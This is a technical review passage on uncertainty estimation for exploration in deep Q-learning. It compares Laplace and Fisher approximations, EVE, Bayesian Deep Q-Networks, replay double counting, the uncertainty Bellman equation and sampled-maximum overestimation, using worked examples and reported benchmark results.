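More recent work gives little new support for a variational diagonal Gaussian over the weights of a Q-network. Van der Vaart and colleagues found that the weights of trained Q-networks have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the usual prior fits poorly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers what a demonstrator wants from its behaviour, keeps the variational approach but places the Gaussian over the optimal action values. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and values at nearby positions have correlated errors. This retains the links that a diagonal Gaussian over weights discards. The correlations matter because adding the same constant to all the action values would leave the demonstrator's predicted behaviour unchanged.

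In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) uses Bayes by Backprop as a baseline in a regression test. The baseline's uncertainty was slightly lower in a gap in the data than on the data. Vashishtha also states that variational methods over weights fail at hard exploration, citing a 2018 paper by Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer. The main Deep Sea experiments do not test this claim directly, because they compare the proposed method with DQN, a Bayesian last layer and an ensemble, but not with a variational Q-network.

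## A Gaussian around a trained network: loss curvature and the last layer

The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a network's weights after ordinary training. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and takes the covariance from the curvature of the loss. A weight gets a small variance if changing it raises the loss steeply, because few values of it then fit the data, and a large variance if changing it hardly affects the loss. Laplace introduced the method in 1774 to approximate integrals, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

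Two deep Q-learning methods use this idea and recompute the Gaussian during training. Epistemic Value Estimation (EVE) puts a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance over all the weights. Bayesian Deep Q-Networks (BDQN) puts one over only the last layer's weights, but with a full covariance for each action.

### From curvature to covariance

Let θ* be the peak of the posterior, which training finds by minimising the squared error plus an L2 penalty. The gradient is zero there, so a second-order Taylor expansion of the negative log posterior has no linear term:

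−log p(θ | data) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at θ*. The right-hand side is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. This Gaussian is the Laplace approximation.

In the two-feature example, after a target of 1 at (1, 1), the negative log posterior is ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + ½w₁² + ½w₂², plus a constant. Its minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3. The matrix of second derivatives has 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, and its inverse gives variances of 2/3 and a covariance of −1/3. The Laplace approximation is exact here because the loss is quadratic. It fails in the earlier example of Q = w² with a target of 0 and very little noise. The data term there is proportional to w⁴, which has no curvature at zero, so the Laplace variance stays at the prior value of 1 when it should be close to 0.

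The Hessian of a neural network is expensive to compute and can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Each transition contributes

(g gᵀ − δ·C) / σ²

where g is the gradient of the action value, C is its matrix of second derivatives, δ is the TD error and σ² is the observation noise. Only the term with C can be negative. Dropping it leaves g gᵀ/σ², the transition's Fisher information. In general, the Fisher information is the average of the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by its own transpose, and it measures how much an observation reveals about the weights. With this replacement, the Laplace covariance is the closed-form posterior for a linear model with gradients in place of features. An extended Kalman filter without evolution noise adds the same quantity for each target, but it uses the gradient at the time the target arrives, whereas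 the Laplace approximation evaluates all the gradients at the final weights.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives a reason to expect a Gaussian posterior in the first place. If n independent observations come from a well-behaved model with true weights θ₀, then as n grows the posterior approaches

N( θ_ML, I(θ₀)⁻¹ / n )

where θ_ML is the maximum likelihood estimate and I is the average Fisher information per observation. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, goes to zero. The standard deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√n. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes, the prior adds a fixed amount of precision while the data add an amount that grows with n, so the prior eventually stops mattering.

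### Conditions that deep Q-learning violates

The theorem requires that different weights give different predictions. Neural networks violate this requirement because swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves every action value unchanged. This matters little in practice, since a Gaussian around any one of the equivalent solutions describes the same function.

Continuous symmetries are a more serious problem. In the small network Q = w₁·w₂, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output. The loss is therefore flat along a curve, and the Fisher information has no inverse. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that the Fisher matrix of a neural network lacks an inverse for a wide range of weights, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) concludes that the Laplace approximation is invalid for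 such models, including deep networks. Practical methods add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix to make it invertible, so the variance in flat directions depends on that constant.

The theorem also describes a limit in which the amount of data grows while the number of weights stays fixed, but an agent needs its uncertainty most at the start, when it has little data. Each transition adds curvature in only one direction of weight space. After 10,000 transitions, a network the size of the 2013 DQN would still have about 670,000 directions in which the data add no curvature, so the prior would still matter strongly.

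Reinforcement learning data cause further problems. Returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards, so they are not independent. The distribution of states changes whenever the policy does. Bootstrapped targets move as the network trains, so no fixed set of true weights generates them, and training may never settle at a minimum. Schmitt and colleagues, who base EVE on the theorem, acknowledge that neural networks cannot satisfy all its conditions. They take the form of the posterior from the theorem and rely on experiments to show that it is useful.

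### Epistemic Value Estimation

EVE first turns the Q-network into a model of returns. A bootstrapped target replaces all rewards after the first step with their estimated mean, so it varies less than a real return. To restore the missing randomness, EVE adds noise:

Z = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ′) + γη

Here θ′ is a set of weights drawn from the current posterior, and η is Gaussian noise. The user sets the variance of η, called the return variance. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian over returns, so its architecture is the same as DQN's.

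The agent in the main experiments works as follows:

1. It acts at random for the first 100 episodes to collect data for the Fisher estimate. After that, it draws one set of weights at the start of each episode and acts greedily on them until the episode ends.
2. It stores the transitions in a replay buffer and adds the number of steps to a counter n.
3. For each training batch, it draws new weights θ′ and uses them to compute the bootstrapped targets.
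4. It moves the mean weights towards these targets with Adam, as an ordinary DQN would.
5. It adds the return noise to the targets, computes the gradient of the squared error again, squares each entry, and mixes the result into a running average f with one entry per weight.

The running average serves as a diagonal Fisher matrix. To draw a set of weights, the agent computes for each weight i

θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + zᵢ / √( nω(fᵢ + ε) )

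where zᵢ is a standard Gaussian draw and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exploration scale ω adjusts the effective number of observations, partly to compensate for overlapping returns. The centre θ is the target network's copy of the mean weights. Compared with DQN, the method needs one extra gradient pass per update and one extra number per weight. Schmitt and colleagues also describe K-FAC, which builds each layer's Fisher matrix from an input matrix and an output matrix, but they did not use it in these tests.

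A diagonal Fisher matrix has the same weakness as a diagonal variational Gaussian. In the two-feature example, keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian gives exactly the variational solution, which is overconfident about the untried input (1, −1).

EVE's constants also depart from Bayes' rule. The constant ε resembles the precision of a prior, but the formula multiplies it by n. A weight that has received no information therefore becomes more certain as the agent gathers experience elsewhere. The return variance works in the opposite direction from observation noise in an ordinary posterior. The average squared gradient in step 5 is

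4(δ² + γ²σ²) · g²

where σ² is the return variance and g² contains the squared entries of the action value's gradient. Raising σ² makes f larger and so makes the posterior narrower, whereas noisier data should leave it wider. The reversal occurs because the log-likelihood gradient assumes a noise variance of 1, whatever value the user chooses for σ². Schmitt and colleagues found that values of σ² from 100 to a million worked well and that larger ones hindered exploration. EVE's covariance can therefore show which weights are more uncertain than others, but experiments, not the theorem, determine its overall size.

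### EVE on bsuite and Deep Sea

Schmitt and colleagues ran EVE on all 468 bsuite tasks with 30 random seeds each. EVE scored almost the same as Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of 20 networks, on every ability that bsuite measures. EVE stores one network, one target network and one diagonal Fisher matrix, which is about a twentieth of the ensemble's parameters. Ordinary DQN scored barely better than random play on the exploration tasks. Both EVE and the ensemble did slightly worse than DQN on tasks that change the scale of the rewards.

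The agent reached the treasure in more than 70% of the 10,000 episodes on a 30 × 30 Deep Sea grid, averaged over 30 seeds. The bsuite evaluation counted a Deep Sea task as solved only if at least 20% of the episodes were optimal. The suite's developers later lowered this threshold to 10%, so exploration scores from after October 2022 may not be directly comparable.

Another experiment examined the uncertainty itself. An agent with a random policy played 100 episodes of the same 30 × 30 task while EVE estimated the action values. The standard deviation of these values generally fell as visits to a state increased, and was much larger for states the agent never visited.

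Deep Sea, however, favours a diagonal covariance. The input is a grid with a 1 in the diver's cell and 0 elsewhere, so every cell has its own weights in the first layer. The weights for an unvisited cell have received no gradients, and observations of other cells reduce their variance only through the growth of n. The difficulty with (1, 1) and (1, −1) arises when two inputs share weights, as images in Atari games do. Two of the three environments in bsuite's exploration score are versions of Deep Sea, so the good overall score does not remove this concern.

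Schmitt and colleagues tuned the exploration settings over powers of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10¹⁰, then used new seeds for the reported results. Performance was stable over several orders of magnitude around the chosen values. They also changed one component of the agent at a time and measured the exploration score, again with 30 seeds.

| Change to EVE | Exploration score |
|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy actions instead of sampled weights | Lower |
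| Targets from the mean weights instead of sampled weights | Much lower |
| No return noise when estimating the Fisher matrix | Lower and more variable |
| ReLU instead of Leaky-ReLU | Dramatically lower |

The epsilon-greedy agent still used sampled weights in its targets, so the drop shows that acting on sampled weights helps. Using the mean weights in the targets hurt performance more, because uncertainty about later states then doesn't affect the values the agent learns for earlier ones.

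The expression for the average squared gradient suggests why the return noise matters. Without that noise, f depends on δ² alone and shrinks as the network learns to match its targets, so better predictions would make the agent less certain. For example, if a typical TD error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, f falls by a factor of 100 and the standard deviation of each weight grows tenfold, as long as ε is small and n has barely changed.

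A Leaky-ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, whereas a ReLU sets them to zero. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that a ReLU's zero gradient interferes with the posterior estimate, and the sampling formula supports this. If a unit is inactive for all recent data, f is zero for its weights and only ε limits their variance. With n = 10,000, ω = 1 and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, their standard deviation would be 1,000. A sample could activate the unit, and these large random weights could then dominate the action values. Switching to Leaky-ReLU did not improve the ordinary DQN, so the activation function alone does not explain EVE's results.

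### Which matrix to invert

The inverse Hessian and the inverse Fisher matrix agree if the model is correct and there is enough data, but they can differ greatly if the assumed noise is wrong. For example, an agent might try the earlier action, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, n times and estimate its mean return while assuming a noise variance of 1. The actual variance of the returns is 25, so the variance of the estimated mean is 25/n. The inverse Hessian gives 1/n because it depends only on the assumed noise. The empirical Fisher, which averages squared gradients over the observed data, is 25 times the Hessian, so its inverse gives 1/(25n), which is 625 times too small. An agent using this variance would become more certain of an action's value as its returns became more random.

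The sandwich covariance corrects this by combining the two matrices:

H⁻¹ F H⁻¹ / n

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss per observation and F is the empirical Fisher. In the example, H is 1 and F is 25, so the result is 25/n, as it should be. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, show that this covariance also approximates how much a prediction would vary if one removed random examples from the training data. They assume that training has settled at a local minimum where the Hessian is invertible, but not that the posterior is Gaussian or that only one minimum exists. These assumptions suit ordinary neural networks better, although a Q-network with moving targets may not meet even these.

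The same paper computes the variance of a prediction with the linearised formula gᵀPg, where P is any of the three covariances. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas EVE runs the network with many sampled weights to measure the same spread. A simple version needs almost no new code, because Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients that can serve as the diagonal Fisher matrix. The paper tests diagonal versions on a smaller, retrained copy of GraphCast, a neural weather model, using four years of held-out data. Ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates on average, but the gradient method came close with much less computation. The tests did not include reinforcement learning.

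### Bayesian Deep Q-Networks

BDQN keeps the covariances that EVE discards, but only in the last layer. The action values are linear in the last hidden layer's outputs, φ(s), so when φ is fixed, the loss is quadratic in the last layer's weights and the Laplace approximation is exact. In BDQN, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar train the earlier layers by gradient descent, as in double DQN, and replace the last layer with Bayesian linear regression.

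For each action a, the algorithm takes sampled transitions in which the agent chose a. Their features form the columns of a matrix Φ, and their bootstrapped targets form a vector y. With a linear model and a zero-mean prior, the posterior over that action's weights is a Gaussian with covariance P = (ΦΦᵀ/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹ and mean PΦy/σ². Each action has a separate Gaussian, so trying one action does not directly change the uncertainty about another in the same state.

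In the Atari experiments, the last hidden layer had 512 units, so the covariance matrix for one action had about 262,000 entries. BDQN recomputed this matrix every 100,000 steps from 100,000 transitions in the replay buffer. Inverting it took less than a second. Over those 100,000 steps, BDQN needed about 12% more forward passes than double DQN but no backpropagation through the last layer.

The agent drew new last-layer weights every 1,000 steps, roughly the length of an episode. It used these sampled weights to choose actions and to pass gradients back to the features. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar warn that drawing weights too often would make these gradients noisy and push the network to learn features that suit many different last layers. For the targets, the agent chose the next action with the sampled weights but computed that action's value with the posterior mean from the last update.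 EVE lost much of its exploration score when its targets used mean weights.

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar also prove that, for a related Thompson sampling algorithm with d features, the total reward lost over T episodes grows roughly as d√T. The proof assumes that the optimal action values are exactly linear in known features, so it does not cover BDQN, which learns its features.

### BDQN on Atari

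BDQN scored higher than double DQN on all 15 Atari games when both trained for the same number of steps. The median score was 2.9 times as high. The table gives scores for six of the games, along with published double DQN scores after 200 million steps.

| Game | Steps | BDQN | Double DQN, same steps | Double DQN, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 100 million | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Amidar | 100 million | 5,520 | 990 | 700 |
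| Assault | 100 million | 8,840 | 2,230 | 5,020 |
| Beam Rider | 70 million | 8,700 | 4,200 | 7,600 |
| Atlantis | 40 million | 3,240,000 | 39,700 | 64,760 |
| Pong | 5 million | 21 | 18.8 | 21 |

The Atlantis agent reached the simulator's limit on episode length. Without that limit, it scored 62 million. But a single game then filled half the replay buffer, and the agent temporarily lost the ability to play the opening.

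These gains are not all due to better exploration. BDQN's learning rate was 0.0025, ten times that of double DQN. When Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar gave double DQN the higher rate, it learned as quickly as BDQN at first but then deteriorated. The higher rate may explain some of BDQN's early speed, while the Bayesian last layer may have made that rate usable. Random exploratory actions also lowered double DQN's scores at the same number of steps. In Pong, its score rose from 18.8 to 21 with these actions almost switched off.

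An earlier method by Nir Levine and colleagues also refitted the last layer by least squares but explored epsilon-greedily, so comparing it with BDQN comes closer to separating the effect of the uncertainty from that of the regression. The two studies had only one game in common, and BDQN did better on it by a factor of 3.6. One game is too little evidence to attribute the general improvement to Thompson sampling. The 15 games also leave out those with very rare rewards, where exploration matters most.

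### Features without uncertainty

BDQN treats the features as known, even in states the agent has never visited. After one target at (1, 1) in the two-feature example, the value at (1, −1) correctly keeps its variance of 2. But if x₁ and x₂ are learned features, the network may map an unvisited state to (0.1, −0.1), where the variance is only 0.02. If it maps that state to (1, 1) instead, the variance is 2/3, the same as in the visited state, because the last layer receives the same input for both.

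Further training can also make an existing covariance wrong. If the second feature changes sign, the features of the state that the agent visited change from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The old covariance then gives that state a variance of 2 and gives the lower variance to inputs the agent may never have seen. Recomputing the covariance from stored transitions corrects this, but the features keep changing between updates.

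Vashishtha tested BDQN on a 20 × 20 Deep Sea grid. It never found the treasure in 10,000 episodes with any of ten seeds, and neither did DQN. Vashishtha attributes the failure to the changing features and to a collapse in which the network gives unvisited states features close to zero, so those states lose their variance whatever the prior. The network's small size could also explain the failure. All the agents in this test had one hidden layer of 20 units, so BDQN's Gaussian for each action covered about 20 weights, while the diver can reach 210 cells. Once the visited cells have given enough data in all 20 feature directions, no remaining cell can have a large variance unless its features are unusually large. EVE avoids this limit on Deep Sea because its Gaussian includes the separate first-layer weights for each cell.

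### A study of BDQN's robustness

*Uncertainty Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared BDQN with epsilon-greedy DQN on simpler tasks and varied six settings of the Bayesian layer. Schwartz ran each BDQN setting with five seeds. The runs lasted one million steps on Deep Sea and 500,000 on the other tasks.

BDQN had little or no advantage where exploration was easy. In a bandit version of the MNIST digits, it chose the correct digit in 50.2% of the last 10,000 steps, compared with an average of 52.3% for the five best DQN agents. On cart pole, the average difference was not significant. Both methods solved the 10 × 10 version of Deep Sea, though BDQN's best runs scored over 10% higher.

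On the 20 × 20 grid, DQN never reached the treasure. The best BDQN setting reached it an average of 16.4 times in 50,000 episodes. Purely random actions would reach it about 0.05 times on average, so BDQN explored far better than chance. But it succeeded in only 0.03% of episodes, and its action values did not converge to the correct values.

The most important setting was the forgetting factor α, which the published BDQN formulas omit but the code includes. At each posterior update, the code multiplies the accumulated sums ΦΦᵀ and Φy by 1 − α before adding a new batch. With batches of 2,000 transitions, the sums settle at the equivalent of 200,000 transitions for α = 0.01 and about 2,200 for α = 0.9. A small α therefore produces a narrow posterior, but the sums then still include features that the network computed long ago.

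The best value was 0.01 on the three easier tasks and 0.9 on the large Deep Sea grid. With the high value, the sampled weights led to a different action from the mean weights in about half the steps. Deep Sea has only two actions, so choosing at random would differ from the mean weights about as often. But the agent kept each draw for 100 steps, or five whole episodes, so it could follow a consistent plan.

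BDQN kept exploring in every test, even when its uncertainty had fallen. This helps if the agent has not yet found the reward, but it lowers the score once the agent has a good policy. A user would therefore have to know in advance how much exploration a task requires, which the posterior should determine.

Schwartz also found that the original BDQN code differs from the published formula. The code uses standard deviations where the formula has variances, and multiplies the covariance by the prior standard deviation, which was 0.001 in the Atari experiments. In directions with plenty of data, the sampled weights would have about a thousandth of the variance the formula gives. The Atari agent may therefore have acted almost greedily on its mean weights much of the time, which makes it harder still to credit Thompson sampling for its scores. The thesis used the published formula.

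Schwartz tuned BDQN more thoroughly than DQN, so the small differences on the easier tasks are weak evidence about which method is better. The comparison of sensitivity to settings was also inconclusive, because the DQN runs on different tasks shared almost no settings.

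## Targets built from the network's own estimates, and replayed data

The closed-form posterior and its approximations assume that every label is a separate measurement of the true action value. Deep Q-learning breaks this assumption because it trains on the same transition from the replay buffer many times, and because each bootstrapped target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong. Both usually make the computed variances too small.

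### One transition, many updates

Suppose the agent in the two-feature example has seen one transition at (1, 1), and a Kalman filter processes it k times. Each pass adds precision as if the observation were new, so the variance of the value falls to 2/(1 + 2k). After one pass this is 2/3, which is what a single observation justifies. After 100 passes it is about 0.01. With a target of 1, the estimate also rises from 2/3 to 0.995, so the agent is almost certain of a number that was partly noise. This is equivalent to processing the observation once with its noise variance divided by k. *Ensemble-Conditional Gaussian Processes (Ens-CGP)* (2026) calls such reuse double counting. It argues that an algorithm that reuses an observation performs regularised optimisation, not Bayesian conditioning, unless it specifies a different model of the data. KOVA's good results as an optimiser fit this description.

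An agent that stores one transition per step and trains on a batch of 32 uses each transition about 32 times before it leaves the buffer. In the example, this reuse would reduce the variance to 0.03.

Replaying a transition can still bring new information. The reward and next state stay the same, but the network's estimate of the next state's value may have improved, which would make the target better. The new target should then replace the old one, but a Kalman filter cannot do this because it has discarded the old target and kept only its effect on the mean and covariance.

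*Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation* (Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues, 2026) presents HGPQ, a method for laboratory experiments with tens to hundreds of episodes. HGPQ keeps every transition and places a separate Gaussian process over the action values at each time step. It avoids the problem by starting again from the prior after each episode, recomputing all the targets and refitting all the Gaussian processes, so each transition counts once, with its latest target. The computation for exact Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of data points, which rules out this approach for a buffer of a million transitions.

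EVE counts environment steps instead, so replay can change its estimate of the average information per transition but not the number of transitions. Another option is to rescale the likelihood. If the agent will use each transition k times, it can multiply the noise variance by k, so that k uses add up to one observation. Spreading the KL term over the batches has the same effect in variational training. The drawbacks are that a new transition has only 1/k of its proper weight at first and that the number of uses varies between transitions.

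Rescaling also slows a Kalman filter, because the noise variance sets the step size as well as the final uncertainty. With k = 100, the first pass in the example moves the estimate by only 2% of the TD error. EVE and variational methods are less affected because they train the means by gradient descent, so they can take many steps on one transition without reducing the uncertainty each time.

A third remedy is to gradually forget old information. *BALI* (2024) computes a Gaussian posterior for each layer of a network from small batches. It notes that repeated passes over the data would shrink the posterior to a single point, so it replaces the running sum of information with an exponential moving average. An average of identical terms doesn't grow, so scaling it to the number of distinct transitions gives the correct 2/3 in the example.

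KOVA forgets by inflating the whole covariance before each update, which only limits the effective number of observations. With η = 0.01, the filter ends up as certain as if it had about 100 observations, even if all of them are the same transition. The inflation also makes the uncertainty about untried actions grow without limit. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023) describes a version that discounts the likelihood but not the prior, which keeps those variances from rising above their starting values. This version is meant to correct for errors from approximations such as linearisation, and it doesn't stop replayed targets from counting repeatedly.

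TAGI-DQN never lets the standard deviation of its observation noise fall below 0.3. This floor limits the influence of each target, but the variance still approaches zero as transitions are reused. Adding a fixed amount of evolution noise keeps the variance above zero, at a level that depends on the amount chosen and not on the data. The table compares the remedies after 100 uses of one transition at (1, 1), with an observation noise of 1.

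| Treatment | Variance of value at (1, 1) | Variance of value at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Transition counted once | 0.67 | 2 |
| Every use counted | 0.01 | 2 |
| Whole covariance inflated, η = 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| Only the likelihood discounted, η = 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Evolution noise of 0.001 per weight | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Noise variance multiplied by 100 | 0.67 | 2 |

### Three treatments of an uncertain target

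Even if every transition counts once, the targets can be wrong. Bloor and colleagues split the error of a target into three parts: the randomness of the reward, the randomness of the next state, and the error in the estimated value of the next state. The first two are independent from one transition to the next, so they average out. Transitions that lead to similar next states share the third, so it does not average out across them.

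Suppose 100 transitions lead from the same state and action to the same successor state. The successor's value has variance 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the rewards have variance 1. The targets all share the error from the successor's value, which has variance 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 after discounting, so their average has variance 3.24 + 0.01 = 3.25. An agent with a very wide prior computes a far smaller variance, 0.01, if it treats the targets as exact apart from reward noise. If it adds 3.24 to the noise of each target but treats the errors as independent, it still computes only 4.24/100, or about 0.04.

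KOVA and BDQN use the first treatment, in which the successor's value is a fixed number. TAGI-DQN uses the second, as does *Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning* (2017), which keeps a Gaussian for each action value and, after each update, replaces the exact posterior with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

Adding noise does protect the estimate from unreliable targets. If the current value has variance 0.1, a target with noise 1 moves the estimate by 9% of the TD error. If the successor's variance of 4 is included, the noise is 4.24 and the estimate moves by only 2.3%. But the added noise cannot make the agent less certain. With current variance v and total noise N, the updated variance is

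vN/(v + N)

which is always below v. In the example it is 0.091 with a fixed target and 0.098 with added noise. Even if the successor's value were completely unknown, the variance would stay at 0.1. *Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning* reports the same behaviour for its more complicated update: the variance fell over a wide range of settings, and zero is its fixed point.

HGPQ deliberately leaves the shared error out of its noise. It estimates the independent part of the error by predicting each target from all the others, which largely cancels their shared error. The shared part remains as a bias, which disappears once the later values are accurate. Across five simulated benchmarks, including a chemical reactor, HGPQ approached the best return in fewer episodes than its competitors. However, its posterior variance does not include uncertainty about later values.

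The third treatment is to compute targets from sampled weights, and its effect depends on how long the agent keeps each sample. If one sampled value function always supplies its own targets, a high value for the successor produces a high value for the earlier action. Across many such functions, the earlier action's value has a variance of at least 3.24. If the agent instead draws new weights for every batch and trains a single mean, the differences between samples average out.

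The scatter of EVE's sampled targets increases the TD errors and therefore the Fisher estimate, which makes the posterior slightly narrower. The scatter does not widen the posterior, because EVE draws new weights for every batch. Schmitt and colleagues found poorer exploration with targets from mean weights. One possible reason is the effect of sampling on the maximum in the target, discussed below.

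*Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) builds the uncertainty into the Bellman update. Its agent, HyperAgent, adds Gaussian noise to match a variance that falls as the agent takes an action in a given state more often. Repeated updates then carry the uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent can also calculate directly how much uncertainty should pass from one step to the one before it. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive such a rule from the ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose the agent has a posterior over the mean rewards μ and the transition probabilities P, and follows a fixed policy. Each draw of μ and P then implies a set of action values:

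Q(s, a) = μ(s, a) + γ · sum of P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states and actions, and π gives the policy's action probabilities. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. If the agent cannot return to a state within an episode, and its beliefs about different states are independent, the current reward is independent of everything that follows. The variance of Q(s, a) is then the variance of μ plus the variance of the discounted sum.
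2. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The variance of the sum is therefore at most a weighted average of terms for the individual next states and actions.
3. Each term contains a product of an uncertain probability and an uncertain value. Its variance splits into a part from the probability, which the largest possible action value bounds, and a part from the value.
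4. Working backwards from the last step of the episode turns this inequality into a bound for every earlier step.

The result is

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² · E[ u(s′, a′) ]

where the average uses the policy and the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. The local uncertainty ν is the variance of the mean reward plus a term for the unknown transitions:

ν(s, a) = Var(μ) + Q_max² · sum over s′ of Var(P)/E[P]

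Q_max is the largest possible absolute action value. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². O'Donoghue and colleagues proved the result for undiscounted episodes of fixed length, and added γ² in their deep learning version.

If the successor has variance 4 and γ = 0.9, the equation adds 0.9² × 4 = 3.24 to the uncertainty of the first action. However often the agent has tried that action, the action's uncertainty stays above 3.24 until the successor's falls. For a fixed policy, u is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the action values, but it does not bound the uncertainty about the best possible policy.

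Adding variances also avoids an error in many exploration bonuses, which add standard deviations along a path. Suppose one action gives a single reward with variance 1, and another leads through ten states whose independent rewards have variance 0.1 each. After n tries of each action, both value estimates have variance 1/n. But the summed standard deviations are 1/√n for the first action and √10/√n for the second, so the agent must try the second action ten times as often to shrink its bonus to the same size. When O'Donoghue and colleagues ran this problem with 500 random seeds, the agent that added variances learned much sooner that the first action was better.

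The bound can be loose. Suppose an action leads with equal, known probability to one of two states, whose values have independent errors with variance 4. Their average has variance 2, so the correct contribution after discounting is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, but the equation gives 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives an equation for the exact posterior variance. Unlike an earlier upper bound, it subtracts the expected spread of the value errors across the possible next states and actions. Here that spread is 2, which gives the correct 0.81 × (4 − 2) = 1.62. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) repeats the result for action values. The exact equation requires a posterior over transition models, which a Q-network does not have.

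In their Atari agent, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated the local uncertainty from the last layer's features, using the same kind of formula as BDQN. A second network output learned u from its own bootstrapped targets. The agent added Gaussian noise, with variance proportional to u, to its action values and chose the action with the highest result. Most of the assumptions fail in this setting because an agent can revisit states, its policy keeps changing, and it can only approximate the local uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues call this version a heuristic. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that the guaranteed bound is too loose in most cases, so its scale has to be chosen heuristically. In the Atari tests, a parameter search set the multiplier on the standard deviation to 0.01.

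The heuristic still worked well. On 57 games, with three runs each, DQN had a median score of 79% of human performance. Replacing epsilon-greedy exploration with exploration based on the learned uncertainty raised this to 95%, and to 126% when the uncertainty targets covered 150 steps at a time. An agent that received the local uncertainty as a reward bonus had a median score of 77%. The 150-step version had a lower mean score than DQN, but one game, Atlantis, dominated the means.

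### Variance alone does not keep a plan together

Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, reply that passing variance back is neither sufficient nor necessary for effective Thompson sampling. They consider a task where the agent must make L correct choices in a row. If its beliefs about different action values are independent, and the distributions for the actions in each state are symmetric around the same value, the agent picks any particular sequence with probability at most 2^−L. A uniformly random agent does equally well. Larger variances don't help, because the draw in one state is unrelated to the draw in the next.

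It is not necessary either, because Thompson sampling depends only on which action has the highest sampled value. Multiplying every sampled value function by 10 multiplies all the variances by 100 but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Janz and colleagues agree that correct variances are desirable for upper confidence bounds, which depend only on the mean and variance.

Their own method fits the posterior to observed rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, so its labels do not contain the network's own estimates. It assumes that the expected reward is linear in learned features φ, with Gaussian weights w. The network also learns successor features ψ, the expected discounted sum of future features under the policy. The action value is then ψ·w, and its variance is ψᵀPψ, where P is the covariance of w. Learning ψ still requires bootstrapping.

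Suppose the first reward has variance 0.1, the next has variance 4, the episode then ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of the first action has variance 0.1 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.34, as in the uncertainty Bellman equation. Its covariance with the value of the second action is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, a correlation of about 0.98, so a sample with a high value for the second action almost always has a high value for the first.

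The method scored higher than the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of 49 Atari games. The two agents differ in more than their covariances, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. Janz and colleagues note that their method may underestimate uncertainty because it treats the transition probabilities implied by ψ as known.

### Sampled maxima and overestimation

Uncertainty about the next state's action values also changes the average target, because Q-learning takes a maximum. If two actions have independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the larger of two sampled values averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. With ten such actions, the largest averages 1.54. If the agent uses the samples only to choose an action, and uses that action's mean as the next-state value, the result is 0. The table also includes the earlier TAGI-DQN example with means of 5 and 4.

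| Value used for the next state | Means 0 and 0 | Means 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mean, as in DQN | 0 | 5 |
| Mean of the sampled best action, as in TAGI-DQN | 0 | 4.76 |
| Largest sampled value, as in EVE | 0.56 | 5.20 |

The excess of 0.56 accumulates through bootstrapping. With γ = 0.9, if every later state has two such actions and their variances stay at 1, the excess in an early value approaches 0.9 × 0.56/(1 − 0.9), or about 5.1. The excess is larger where the agent is more uncertain, and it raises the mean values of earlier states, so it works like an exploration bonus. This may be why EVE explored better with sampled targets.

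The same arithmetic explains overestimation in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates of them have independent errors with variance 1. The larger estimate then averages 0.56, although the correct target is 0. Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the next action with one set of weights and estimating its value with another.

TAGI-DQN separates choosing an action from valuing it, but this is less effective against this kind of error because both steps use the same means. If those means have independent errors with variance 1 and the agent samples around them with variance 1, the mean of the chosen action is too high by 0.40 on average. This is less than 0.56, but an independent second set of estimates would remove the bias completely.

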